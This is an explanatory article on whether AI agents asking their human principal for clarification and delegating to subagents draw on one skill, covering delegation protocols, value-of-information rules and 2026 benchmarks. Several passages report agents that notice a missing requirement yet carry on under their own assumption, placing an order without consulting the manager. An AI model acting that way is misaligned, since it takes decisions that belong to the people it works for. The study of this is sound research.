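# Asking humans for clarification and delegating to AI subagents: one skill or two?

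## What is the difference between asking the user and calling a subagent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a file reader and reading the results. Agents often start work without everything they need, because the instructions leave something out or the facts are in documents they have not opened. An agent can then ask the person it works for, called its principal (many papers and products say "user"), or send another agent to find out. An agent that splits up a task, hands out the parts and combines the results is an orchestrator, and an agent it creates or calls for one part is a subagent.

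An agent asks the user or calls a subagent when it is missing information, so the two could be one skill. If they are, an agent that has learned to get answers from subagents should also know when to ask a person. But asking a person might be a separate habit that developers have to train on its own.

Suppose a purchasing manager tells an agent to choose a supplier for a batch of motor housings and draft the order. A dozen suppliers have sent quotes, which are in a shared folder. The agent needs their prices and delivery times, and a subagent can read the quotes and return a table. The agent also needs to know the latest delivery date the manager can accept. That date may be in a production plan, but it may just as easily be known only to the manager, in which case a subagent can't find it by reading documents. If the cheapest supplier delivers in ten weeks and the next cheapest in four,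 the choice depends on that date.

An agent that orders from the ten-week supplier without a word to the manager may have failed in either of two ways. Perhaps it never registered that the date mattered. Or perhaps it wrote in its working notes that the manager had given no deadline, assumed that ten weeks would do, and carried on. The order looks the same in both cases. (Noticing a gap, in this context, means only that the agent's output or behaviour identifies the missing item. It implies nothing about an inner life.)

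### Two tool calls

The harness is the software around the agent's model that supplies its instructions, tools and context and runs the loop of actions. It gives the model each tool's name and a description of its arguments. When the model writes a call in the right format, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Developers can offer a subagent as a tool that takes an instruction, and the manager as a tool that takes a question. In both cases the model sends a message and receives text, and the tool's name and description may be the only things that show it whether a person or another model wrote the reply.

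*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces notation for delegation. An orchestrator pursues a user's goal $G$. At each step it takes an action $a_t$, receives an observation $o_t$, and moves to a new state $s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, a_t, o_t)$, where the state includes the history so far.

A general orchestrator can act on its environment directly, with shell commands, web operations or code edits (the set of these actions is written $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{env}}$). It can also call Delegate, which hands a subtask to a subagent, or Finish, which ends the run with an answer $y$. The orchestrator in AOrchestra has only Delegate and Finish, so it must use a subagent even to open a file.

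Ruan and colleagues describe every subagent as $\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$, where $I$ is an instruction with its criteria for success, $C$ is the context the orchestrator has selected, $T$ is a set of tools, and $M$ is the model the subagent runs on. The subagent sees only $I$ and $C$ when it starts, and it can use only the tools in $T$. It typically returns a short summary, any files or references it produced, and error messages if it failed.

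AOrchestra has no action for consulting the user. Adding one is easy on paper:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{ask}} = \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{env}} \cup \{\mathrm{Delegate}(\Phi),\ \mathrm{Ask}(q),\ \mathrm{Finish}(y)\},$$

where $q$ is a question to the principal. In the supplier task, a good run might then have three steps. The orchestrator delegates, with the instruction "list price, minimum order and delivery time for each quote", a file reader as the tool and a cheap model to do the reading. It receives the table, sees that delivery times run from four weeks to ten, and asks the manager for the latest acceptable date. She answers "six weeks from today", and the orchestrator finishes with the cheapest supplier who can meet that.

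The notation obscures an asymmetry between the arguments of Delegate and Ask. Delegate takes four arguments, and the orchestrator sets them all, deciding what the subagent knows, what it can do and which model it runs on. Ask takes only a question. The agent asks the manager because she has her own context, which the agent can neither choose nor inspect.

There is a further asymmetry in what the replies are about. Ruan and colleagues set the orchestrator the objective of maximising

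$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{Success}(G)\} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{Cost}(\tau)\big],$$

the probability of success less a weighted cost for the whole run $\tau$, which may count tokens, tool calls, delay or money. The user's goal $G$ is an input here. A table of quotes tells the orchestrator more about the world in which it pursues $G$. The manager's answer tells it more about $G$, since "choose a supplier" with no deadline leaves open which choices would count as success. One can still put a value on either answer in the same way, as the improvement in the decision less the cost of getting it, but the uncertainty sits in different places.

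### What changes with the answerer

The most obvious difference is who has the missing information. A subagent can find information through its tools or work it out from what it finds. It can infer the manager's deadline from last year's orders, perhaps correctly, but it cannot look up a preference that nobody has written down. The agent often cannot tell in advance whether the information it needs is written down. The deadline might be in the production plan, so it sometimes makes sense to search before asking the user.

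Delay differs as well, and asking the user can be faster or slower than calling a subagent. In *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026), Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a coding session with four subagents, three of which took roughly twelve, seven and five and a half minutes. Because they ran in parallel, the wait was about twelve minutes instead of about twenty-five. A manager could answer the question about the deadline in ten seconds if she were at her desk, but she could take all day if she were on a flight, and the agent would then have to wait or proceed on an assumption.

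Garg worried most about subagents filling up the orchestrator's context. Twice, a status check on a running subagent copied its full transcript into that context, where it stayed for every later step. The first copy alone ran to tens of thousands of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The orchestrator's own assessment of the session was that this wasted more than the subagents' duplicated work did, which Garg treats as a hypothesis. People have limited attention too. Garg considered making the orchestrator wait for his approval before it launched any subagent, but dropped the idea because he expected that he would soon approve the requests without thinking. That is one engineer's forecast about himself, but it points to a real effect of asking, which is that one question can lower the quality of the answers to later ones.

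The user also has authority that a subagent lacks. When a subagent reports that a supplier delivers in four weeks, the orchestrator has evidence that it can check against the PDF. When the manager says that she needs the parts in six weeks, her statement settles the requirement, because the order exists to serve her needs. She can still be wrong about facts. If she remembers a delivery time of three weeks and the quote lists four, the quote is the better source. But only she can relax the deadline or approve an order above budget, and the agent may need to ask for that approval even when it already knows every relevant fact.

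The last difference is that a subagent may share its orchestrator's blind spots, since it may run on the same model and interpret requests the same way. Choosing another model for $M$ helps, but the subagent still works from an instruction and a context that the orchestrator wrote. An orchestrator that has overlooked the delivery date will probably leave it out of the instruction. Garg found a mild version of this problem: "skills", files of guidance for a kind of work, did not pass from the main session to its subagents unless the orchestrator passed them on explicitly. The manager has different blind spots. She may have left out the deadline because it is so obvious to her. This is an inference from how people build these systems, and it does not establish how often an orchestrator and its subagents miss the same thing. A subagent with a fresh context might well do better than its orchestrator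 and report unprompted that the delivery times vary by six weeks.

Subagents may also need to ask questions. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a subagent can pause when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve locally, such as an ambiguous task or a missing tool. It sends the orchestrator a summary of its status, a request and the evidence for it. The orchestrator can then revise the subagent's harness (used more narrowly in the paper to mean one subagent's subgoal, context, tools and budget) and let it continue with its earlier work intact. The orchestrator's role is roughly that of the manager in its own case, since it set the subagent's task and can change it. But the orchestrator may not know the deadline either, in which case it has to ask the manager.

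### How protocols carry the question

Three open standards show how engineers have built these routes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications, called clients, to servers that offer tools and data. Its current version is dated 2026-07-28. The next is targeted for 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

Suppose the firm's ordering system is a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and the client calls its tool for placing orders without the required delivery date. Under MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server can return a result of type "input required" that contains one or more requests. The client gathers the answers and sends the original call again with them attached. The same type of result can hold a request for a person and a request for a model. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip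 Requests*, writes that elicitation asked the user a question, while sampling borrowed the client's model.

For elicitation, the Model Context Protocol requires the client to show which server is requesting the information and to let the user decline or cancel. The server must handle three responses: the user may submit an answer, refuse, or close the dialog without choosing. Passwords and payment details must go through a separate web page so that they never enter the model's context. A server may send elicitation requests only to a client that has declared support for them. A developer who runs an agent unattended can therefore choose not to declare support, and the tool then cannot use elicitation to get the date from the manager.

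In sampling, a server sends a prompt to a language model through the client. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* recommends that a person always be able to deny the request, and that users be able to edit the prompt before it is sent and review the model's reply before the server receives it. One request to a model could therefore interrupt a person twice.

The maintainers have now deprecated sampling. In the changelog for the July version, Model Context Protocol (2026) advises server developers to call model providers' APIs directly. Existing uses will keep working for at least twelve months. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging* explains that human approval, model selection and security made the feature hard to implement, and that few clients adopted it. Elicitation stays, so MCP keeps a standard way for servers to ask the user questions, while servers call models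 through their own code, outside the client's approval step. This is not evidence that the two abilities are separate in a model, because the maintainers were solving an engineering problem, and the server that makes either kind of request may be ordinary software with no language model in it.

The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives "a confirmation or a missing parameter" as examples of what a tool may need from the user. A tool can therefore use the same kind of request to ask for approval or information. There, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomes the feature as a way to have users confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before the tool acts.

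The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, uses MCP's elicitation format but lets the agent itself ask the user a question through the client, which makes it the closer match to the Ask action. Agent Client Protocol's *Elicitation stabilized* (2026) announced on 24 July 2026 that the feature was stable.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents work together without seeing each other's internal state, even if different companies built them. One agent acts as the client and gives a task to a remote agent. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that in version 1.0 the task is always in one of nine states, and the state determines what the client has to do. If the remote agent needs something, the task enters the "input required" state and the question goes back to the client. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also had a separate state for tasks that needed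 further credentials.

The client's code then determines who answers. In the AG2 framework, the client runs a function that supplies the reply, and the task continues. The sample function in AG2's *Advanced* waits for a person to type, but a developer could write one that calls a language model instead. EMQX's *Send Follow-Up Turns Using Task.context_id and Resume Interrupted Tasks* has the first agent prompt its user and then resume the second agent's task. The message format does little to distinguish these cases, because the A2A Protocol has only two message roles, "user" and "agent", and the client writes as "user" even when it is an agent. If a remote purchasing agent asks for the delivery deadline, the manager may answer or an orchestrator may guess, and either reply will have the role "user".

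Giving a subagent authority is harder than giving it text. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that MCP's authorization system still assumes a person who approves access in a browser. Callers are increasingly agents that act for someone who is absent or that delegate narrower powers to subagents, and a standard way to handle such delegation is planned but not yet finished.

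### Three hypotheses

So the machinery is compatible with one ability or with several. If the agent that ordered from the ten-week supplier also reliably sends a subagent whenever a price is missing, there are at least three accounts of what it has and lacks.

On the simplest account, asking the user and calling a subagent both use the same skill of recognising a gap, framing a query and using the reply, and it matters little who is asked. Two results would support this account: training agents only to query subagents also leads them to ask people good questions at the right moments, and training them only to ask people also improves how they query subagents.

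Alternatively, these are two separate skills, each with its own way of detecting what is missing, so an agent can notice a gap in its documents but miss one in its instructions. The evidence for this would be that, among agents of similar general ability, performance at one skill does not predict performance at the other, and that training one does not even change how well an agent detects the gaps relevant to the other.

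The remaining possibility is that asking and delegating share the ability to notice what is missing, but asking also depends on a separate disposition to defer, that is, to leave a decision with the principal. This account would fit best if practice with subagents made agents better at identifying what only the manager could tell them, but they asked her more often only after training or instructions aimed at asking.

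## Can one decision rule cover both?

Decision theory can assign a value to an answer before anyone gives it. The value depends on what the answer would change and how reliable it is, whether a person or a program answers. An agent can therefore use the same formula to decide when to ask the manager and when to send a subagent. But a shared formula doesn't imply a single skill, because the agent must also estimate what each source knows, and making those estimates may take different skills.

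### What an answer is worth

Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint the 1966 paper in which the engineer Ronald Howard worked out the value of information. His example is a company that bids for a contract, which goes to the lowest bidder. The company does not know what the work will cost it, and considers any figure from 0 to 1 equally likely. Nor does it know the lowest competing bid, which could equally be anything from 0 to 2. A bid of $b$ wins with probability $1 - b/2$ and then earns $b - 1/2$ on average, so the expected profit is

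$$\left(1 - \tfrac{b}{2}\right)\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The best bid is 5/4, and the expected profit is then 27/96.

Howard next imagines a clairvoyant who will reveal one of the unknowns for a fee. If the company learns its own cost, it can adjust its bid, and the expected profit rises to 28/96. If it learns the lowest competing bid, it can bid just below that figure, or stay out when the contract would be unprofitable, and the expected profit doubles to 54/96. Knowing its cost is worth 1/96, and knowing the competing bid is worth 27/96. The range of possible competing bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the competing bid is worth 27 times as much. The company can do more with that knowledge because the competing bid determines whether a given bid wins.

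In general, if $a$ is an action, $y$ an answer and $U$ the utility of the outcome, the value of the information is

$$\mathrm{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, y]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a],$$

the expected result of choosing after the answer, less the expected result of choosing now. If the agent would pick the same supplier whatever the manager said about the deadline, her answer is worth nothing to this decision.

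Since a clairvoyant is never wrong, this value is also the most that anyone should pay a real source. Howard notes that the analysis can extend to imperfect sources, including those that suffer from "incompetence or mendacity or both". He also finds that knowing both unknowns is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. In the supplier task, the two sources together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, because once a subagent has found the deadline in the production plan, the manager's answer adds nothing.

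*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes an agent's decision to seek clarification mid-task as a special case of this problem. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the formula into a method for language models. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, proposes some questions, and simulates the user's replies to each. After each simulated reply, it updates the probabilities and estimates how much better its final choice would be. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty for asking, or acts if no question is worth the penalty. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The agent in these tests can only ask the user or commit to an action, but the formula does not require the replies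 to come from a user.

### The supplier calculation

Suppose the right supplier is worth 100 to the purchasing manager and the wrong one is worth nothing. Without the deadline, the agent guesses right 40% of the time, so guessing is worth 40. Asking the manager always identifies the right supplier, but the interruption and the wait subtract 15, so asking is worth 85.

The agent could instead send a subagent to look for the deadline in the production plan and old emails. The search costs 2 and succeeds 30% of the time. Otherwise the subagent reports that it found nothing. If the agent then guesses, the result is $0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 40 - 2 = 56$, which is much worse than asking. But if it asks the manager whenever the search fails, it nets

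$$100 - 2 - 0.7 \times 15 = 87.5.$$

Searching first beats asking straight away because it spares the manager 30% of the questions. If the search succeeds with probability $s$, this plan nets $100 - 2 - 15(1 - s)$, which is more than 85 when $15s > 2$. The break-even success rate is $2/15$, or about 13%. The value of a right choice and the accuracy of a guess have dropped out. They determine whether the deadline is worth finding at all, and once it is, the agent needs only the two costs and the chance that the search works to decide what to do first. (The sum leaves out repeated searches, the manager's limited attention, and any separate value in deferring to her when her preferences are uncertain.)

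A rule that looks only one step ahead gets this example wrong. Dong and colleagues' method compares acting now with acting after one more answer. Asking the manager raises the expected result from 40 to 100, a net gain of 45 after deducting 15 for the question. Searching raises it to 58, a net gain of 16 after deducting 2 for the search. If a developer added the search to the method's list of questions, the agent would therefore ask the manager first and end up with 85. To find the better plan, which starts with the search, the agent has to consider everything it could do afterwards, including asking the manager. The loss is only 2.5 here, and Dong and colleagues did not design the method for this choice, but the example shows that adding delegation as an option is not enough to make a rule for asking cover both.

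### Strategic decision support

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, apply one rule to people and tools. They use "support" for any outside help, whether it comes from a person, a database or another model. The agent first produces an output $Y_0$ for its input $X$ on its own. With support it would produce $Y_1$. An indicator $g$ is 1 if support materially improves the output and 0 if it does not. For a task with a checkable answer, $g$ is 1 only when $Y_0$ is wrong and $Y_1$ is right. The value of support is the probability of such an improvement, given what the agent has in front of it:

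$$\mathrm{val}(x, y_0) = \mathbb{P}(g = 1 \mid X = x,\ Y_0 = y_0).$$

The costly mistake, in this framework, is to act alone when support would have helped. Let $a = 1$ if the agent seeks support and $a = 0$ if it does not. The missed-support error is $\mathbb{P}(a = 0 \mid g = 1)$, the share of the cases where support would help in which the agent goes without it. An agent could bring this error to zero by seeking support every time, so Kiyani and colleagues look for the policy that seeks it least often while keeping the error within a limit $\varepsilon$:

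$$\min_a\ \mathbb{E}[a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(a = 0 \mid g = 1) \le \varepsilon.$$

They prove that the best policy is to seek support whenever $\mathrm{val}$ is above some threshold $\tau^*$, with a weighted coin toss if necessary for cases exactly at the threshold. Every request adds the same amount to the total, but some help more than others to meet the limit. A request in a case with a value of 0.6 catches, on average, 0.6 of a case where support helps. The agent therefore needs the fewest requests if it starts with the highest values and stops as soon as the error is within the limit. Any other policy that meets the limit replaces some high-value requests with lower-value ones, so it needs at least as many.

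Suppose a manager's purchase requests are equally likely to give no deadline, a vague one, or an exact one. Her answer to a question would improve 60% of the orders with no deadline, 30% of those with a vague one, and 10% of those with an exact one. If the agent asks whenever the deadline is missing or vague, it asks about two in three orders and catches 90% of the cases where her answer would help. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, no policy can meet that limit with fewer questions.

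This threshold comes from a tolerated error, while the supplier calculation started from prices, but one can convert between them. If support turns a worthless choice into one worth 100 and a question costs 15, asking beats guessing whenever $\mathrm{val}$ is above 0.15. For a search that costs 2, the threshold is 0.02. Kiyani and colleagues weight every request equally, consider one kind of support at a time, and leave the choice among several sources to future work. An agent can therefore use their rule to decide whether to ask the manager, or whether to search, but not which to do first.

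### Why the agent must sometimes ask at random

In practice nobody knows $\mathrm{val}$. Kiyani and colleagues replace it with a score between 0 and 1, and their algorithm adjusts the threshold, now called $\lambda$, as cases come in. But the agent learns whether support helps only when it seeks support. An agent that wrongly concludes that the manager's input is useless on routine orders will stop asking about them, so it will never see evidence that it was wrong.

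So the algorithm always seeks support when the score reaches the threshold, and below the threshold it still seeks support with a small probability $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.1, the agent asks in about one in ten of these cases, so the algorithm gives each one where support helps ten times the usual weight, to make up for the nine it did not see. With a target error $\alpha$ and a step size $\eta$, the update after support has helped is

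$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \frac{\eta}{p_t}\Big[(1 - p_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t < \lambda_t\} - \alpha\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the score and $p_t$ is the probability with which the agent sought support, either 1 or $\mu$. Take a target of 20% and a step size of 0.01. When a random request below the threshold helps, the threshold falls by 0.07, so the agent will seek support more often. When a request above the threshold helps, the threshold rises by 0.002. Support that does not help leaves it where it was. These movements balance when the agent is missing one in five of the cases where support would help, which is the target.

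Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error stays near the target without any assumption about where the cases come from, but the guarantee is loose when there are few cases. With $\mu$ at 0.1 and 95% confidence, one term in their bound still allows an excess error of 10 percentage points after about 35,000 cases in which support would help. The error did settle at the target in all their experiments, and an agent working for one purchasing manager would have to rely on that result more than on the bound. The random questions would also take up her time, since the agent would consult her on a tenth of the orders it expected to handle well alone. When Kiyani and colleagues varied $\mu$ from 0.05 to 0.70 in a medical diagnosis test with GPT-4o-mini, higher values brought the error to its target faster and more smoothly but used more support.

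### Four tests

The experiments use four data sets. In DDXPlus, the agent diagnoses a patient from the main complaint and initial symptoms, and support provides answers to follow-up questions, examination findings and laboratory results. In WikiSQL, the agent answers a question about a table, and support means writing and running a database query. In VirtualHome, the agent plans a household chore, and support provides the locations of objects and other constraints, as a resident might. In MATH, the agent solves hard competition problems and can ask an expert up to three questions. The expert may explain a step but not give the answer.

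WikiSQL is a clear case of tool use. The other data sets simulate human help without human participants. The medical findings and household details came from the data sets, and a DeepSeek model served as the expert in MATH. The MATH test is therefore closer to calling a subagent than to asking a user.

As a baseline, Kiyani and colleagues let each model produce its own answer and then decide whether to request support. The table shows results for three models released in 2024 and 2025. The last column gives the error from requesting support at random, at the same rate as the model. This error equals 100% minus the request rate.

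| Data set | Model | Support would help | Model requests it | Missed-support error | Error of a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Qwen-2.5-7B | 11% | 23% | 71% | 77% |
| DDXPlus | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 34% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| DDXPlus | GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 54% | 28% | 46% |
| WikiSQL | Qwen-2.5-7B | 24% | 76% | 11% | 24% |
| WikiSQL | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 46% | 43% | 54% |
| WikiSQL | GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 30% | 63% | 70% |
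| VirtualHome | Qwen-2.5-7B | 42% | 42% | 58% | 58% |
| VirtualHome | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51% | 63% | 34% | 37% |
| VirtualHome | GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 49% | 46% | 51% |
| MATH | Qwen-2.5-7B | 17% | 28% | 71% | 72% |
| MATH | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4% | 65% | 14% | 35% |
| MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 53% | 37% | 47% |

In two of the twelve rows, the model's error equals the coin's to the nearest percentage point, and in a third, Qwen on MATH, it is only 0.2 points lower. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for instance, requested more findings for about half the patients in DDXPlus, but it was no more likely to request them when they would have corrected its diagnosis. On MATH it requested help with 65% of the problems, although only 4% benefited. It probably asked so often partly because it was told in the prompt that asking was worthwhile if there was any doubt about its work. The models are also fairly old, so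 these figures may not hold for current ones.

Kiyani and colleagues then set the algorithm's target error to match each model's own and measured how much support the algorithm needed. When the algorithm learned its score from a numerical representation of the prompt, it needed less support than the model in all twelve rows. When it combined such a representation with the model's stated confidence that support would help, it needed less in eleven. With stated confidence alone, the results were erratic, and the algorithm sometimes used more support than the model did.

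For Gemini-2.5-Flash on DDXPlus, a score based only on the prompt did about as well as one that also used the model's answer or its reasoning. The prompt evidently contained usable signs that support would help, and the model made little use of them in its own decisions. But the algorithm learned its score from feedback on earlier patients, so the score may reflect which kinds of patient usually need more tests rather than what is missing in the current case.

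The missed-support error also leaves out cases where support makes a correct answer wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B diagnosed 37.4% of patients correctly without the extra findings and 36.9% with them. Since the findings corrected about 11% of its diagnoses, they must have turned about 11% from right to wrong. Only the corrections count towards the error, so by this measure Qwen should have requested more findings, even though they didn't improve its overall accuracy.

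### From one rule to one skill

The same algorithm worked for both a database and a simulated resident, which is good evidence that one rule can govern both kinds of request. But the algorithm had to learn its score separately for each model and data set. The same medical findings that did not help Qwen raised Gemini's accuracy on DDXPlus from 49.8% to 76.5%. Kiyani and colleagues conclude that how much support can help depends on the combination of task, model and kind of support.

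The formula requires some of the same judgments whether the agent is considering a question to a human or a search by a subagent. In both cases, the agent must estimate what it could achieve by acting now and recognize that the delivery date could change the choice of supplier. An agent that is bad at either judgment will be bad at both asking and delegating, and to that extent the formula supports the idea of a shared skill.

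The value of acting after the answer depends on who answers. To value a search, the agent has to estimate whether anyone wrote the deadline down and whether a subagent with the available tools would find it. To value a question, it has to estimate whether the manager has settled on a deadline, whether she would understand the question, and how much the interruption would disrupt her. An agent could learn a lot about the firm's files from thousands of searches without learning anything about the manager. A bad estimate can lead to the wrong choice even if the agent's arithmetic is correct. If the search succeeds 5% of the time and the agent believes it succeeds 30% of the time, it will search first and net 83.75 on average, when asking right away would have netted 85.

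In the table, GPT-4o-mini beat the coin by the most of the three models on DDXPlus (18 points) but by the least on WikiSQL (7 points). If a single ability to judge when help is needed explained both results, we would expect the models to rank more similarly on the two datasets. This is weak evidence, because there are only three models and the margins also depend on how often each one makes requests.

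A subagent that runs on the orchestrator's own model may share its mistakes. For example, the production plan might give the date when assembly starts, which the orchestrator would mistake for the latest acceptable delivery date. If the subagent makes the same mistake and reports the date as found, the orchestrator has no reason to ask the manager. The supplier calculation assumed that every failed search was visible. If, in a fraction $w$ of all cases, the subagent instead returns a wrong date and the orchestrator accepts it, each of those cases yields nothing, whereas a visible failure followed by a question would have yielded 85. Searching first then nets $87.5 - 85w$, which is no better than asking once $w$ reaches about 3%.

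How often a subagent repeats the agent's own mistakes is an open question. Kiyani and colleagues did not vary whether the helper shared the agent's model, and on MATH the helper was a different, stronger model. The formula can account for a source's mistakes only if the agent knows roughly how often the source makes them, and an agent prone to the same mistakes would have trouble estimating that.

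An agent's behaviour can also fit the rule when it has some other cause. In the supplier task, guessing becomes the better choice when a question costs more than 60, so an agent that never asks the manager behaves as if the cost were above that. It may overestimate the cost of interrupting her, or its training may have left it with a habit of carrying on without her whatever the cost. We can make the rule fit either agent by choosing a suitable cost, so the fit is not evidence that the agent is weighing anything. A better test would be to tell the agent that the cost of a question has fallen or risen, and see whether it asks more or less often.

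## How well do agents notice what only a person can tell them?

The supplier calculation assumed the agent already knew it lacked a deadline. In practice, an agent has to notice that first. Researchers can test this by taking a task that models can solve, removing information they need, and letting them ask for it. If a model solves the complete task but fails the altered one, it either missed the gap, noticed it but carried on without asking, or asked badly.

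Five studies from 2026 use roughly this method. All of them find that agents perform much worse when information is missing, and that asking recovers only part of the loss. They disagree about which models ask too little.

### Planting a gap

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks built at Scale AI. The team released 200 in April and kept 100 private as a test set. In half of the 300 tasks, the agent must repair or extend a real code base. In the other half, it must turn a question in English into a database query. Annotators altered every task to contain three to five blockers, which are planted gaps that prevent a correct solution until the agent asks about them. The tasks contain 1,131 blockers in all.

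About 42% of the blockers are omissions, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which could mean different countries to different users. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request that asks for statistics on northern California schools but names southern ones.

The answers exist only in a registry that the agent cannot open. Annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. Two automated checks then selected tasks that models can complete with the answers but rarely by guessing. Reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time when they could not ask, and at least one had to approach 90% success when given all the answers.

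The agent asks a question by calling a tool named ask_human. The open model Llama 3.3 70B compares the question with the registry. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Vague questions get no answer, and a question that touches several blockers gets the answer to at most one.

Elfeki and colleagues report two scores. The first is pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The second, Ask-F1, measures the questions themselves. If $P$ (precision) is the share of the agent's questions that hit a blocker and $R$ (recall) is the share of blockers that it resolved, then

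$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

On a task with five blockers, an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks a single good question has perfect precision and a recall of 20%, and scores 33%. An agent that asks five questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker, scores 80%.

### What models do when they have to decide

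Each model attempted the tasks with all the answers supplied and again with only the ask_human tool.

| Domain | Model | pass@3, full information | pass@3, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Database | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 28.7% | 1.7 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 52.7% | 6.6 |
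| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62.0% | 4.5 |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 35.7% | 1.5 |
| Programming | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 37.9% | 1.8 |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 41.6% | 2.7 |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28.2% | 4.7 |

(The Ask-F1 values for programming are a little lower than the precision and recall beside them imply. That would happen if the researchers averaged the score task by task.)

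The drops in pass@3 are very large, partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task to pass, so an agent that misses a moderate share of blockers fails most tasks. Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent resolves each independently with probability 0.62, which was Claude's recall on the database tasks. It would resolve all four in $0.62^4 \approx 15\%$ of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 38% of the time, which matches Claude's actual pass@3. The exact match is partly luck, because Claude fails some tasks even with full information. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4-Pro less than 1% against an actual 17%, probably because its successes are concentrated in a few tasks. Still, a pass@3 of 38% is compatible with an agent that asks about well over half of what it should.

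GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, asked one question per database task, and these tasks have four blockers on average. Since a question resolves at most one blocker, the model could not have resolved more than about a quarter of them, however good its questions were.

On the programming tasks, no model resolved even half of the blockers. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that agents can always make a plausible guess from general engineering practice, whereas the terms in a company's database are more obviously specific to that company. Claude asked more programming questions than there were blockers, but nearly three in four didn't address one, so its problem lay more in finding the right thing to ask about than in being reluctant to ask.

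These scores do not distinguish an agent that never noticed it was missing information from one that noticed and went ahead anyway. Elfeki and colleagues read the failed runs, and their reading suggests that both happen.

### Looking before asking

Elfeki and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with the ask_human tool but without access to the database or the notes that explain its business terms. The model's recall fell from 63% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself.

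In one task, the request mentions a school's "overall" rating, and seven columns in the database have similar labels. The agent has no reason to think the word is ambiguous from the request alone, so it thinks to ask only after it has opened the table.

So asking a person well depends partly on searching well, which gives limited support to the idea of a shared skill. The ablation covers only one model in one domain, and it shows that exploring is necessary for noticing these gaps but doesn't show that it is sufficient. An agent could explore thoroughly, see the seven columns and pick one without asking.

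It also suggests a difficulty for orchestrators, though nobody tested this here. If an orchestrator sends a subagent to read the tables and gets back a summary, the seven columns may never reach the orchestrator's context. The subagent would have to recognise that the user should choose among them, and say so in its report.

### How much asking recovers

Some gaps are visible at or near the start of a task. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, cut phrases from the instructions but left the environment unchanged. One of their office tasks was to colour the header cells of a spreadsheet sky blue and centre the text. The altered version calls for a colour change but doesn't specify the colour.

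A language model proposed the cuts, and the researchers ran agents on the resulting task variants. They called a variant outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if attempts ended differently, and benign if agents reliably filled in the missing information themselves. The final set has 285 variants of tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (use of many tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (programming problems). A language model with access to the removed phrases simulates the user. It answers questions about those phrases and tells the agent to use its own judgment on everything else.

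Each cell below gives the share of runs in which the model asked at least once, followed by its pass@3 on the altered tasks without and with the user.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%; 47 → 78 | 48%; 32 → 39 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%; 39 → 71 | 79%; 29 → 35 | 11%; 79 → 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%; 46 → 72 | 18%; 32 → 37 | 12%; 69 → 73 |
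| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%; 44 → 65 | 32%; 32 → 36 | 0%; 73 → 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97%; 42 → 74 | 87%; 34 → 40 | 81%; 69 → 91 |

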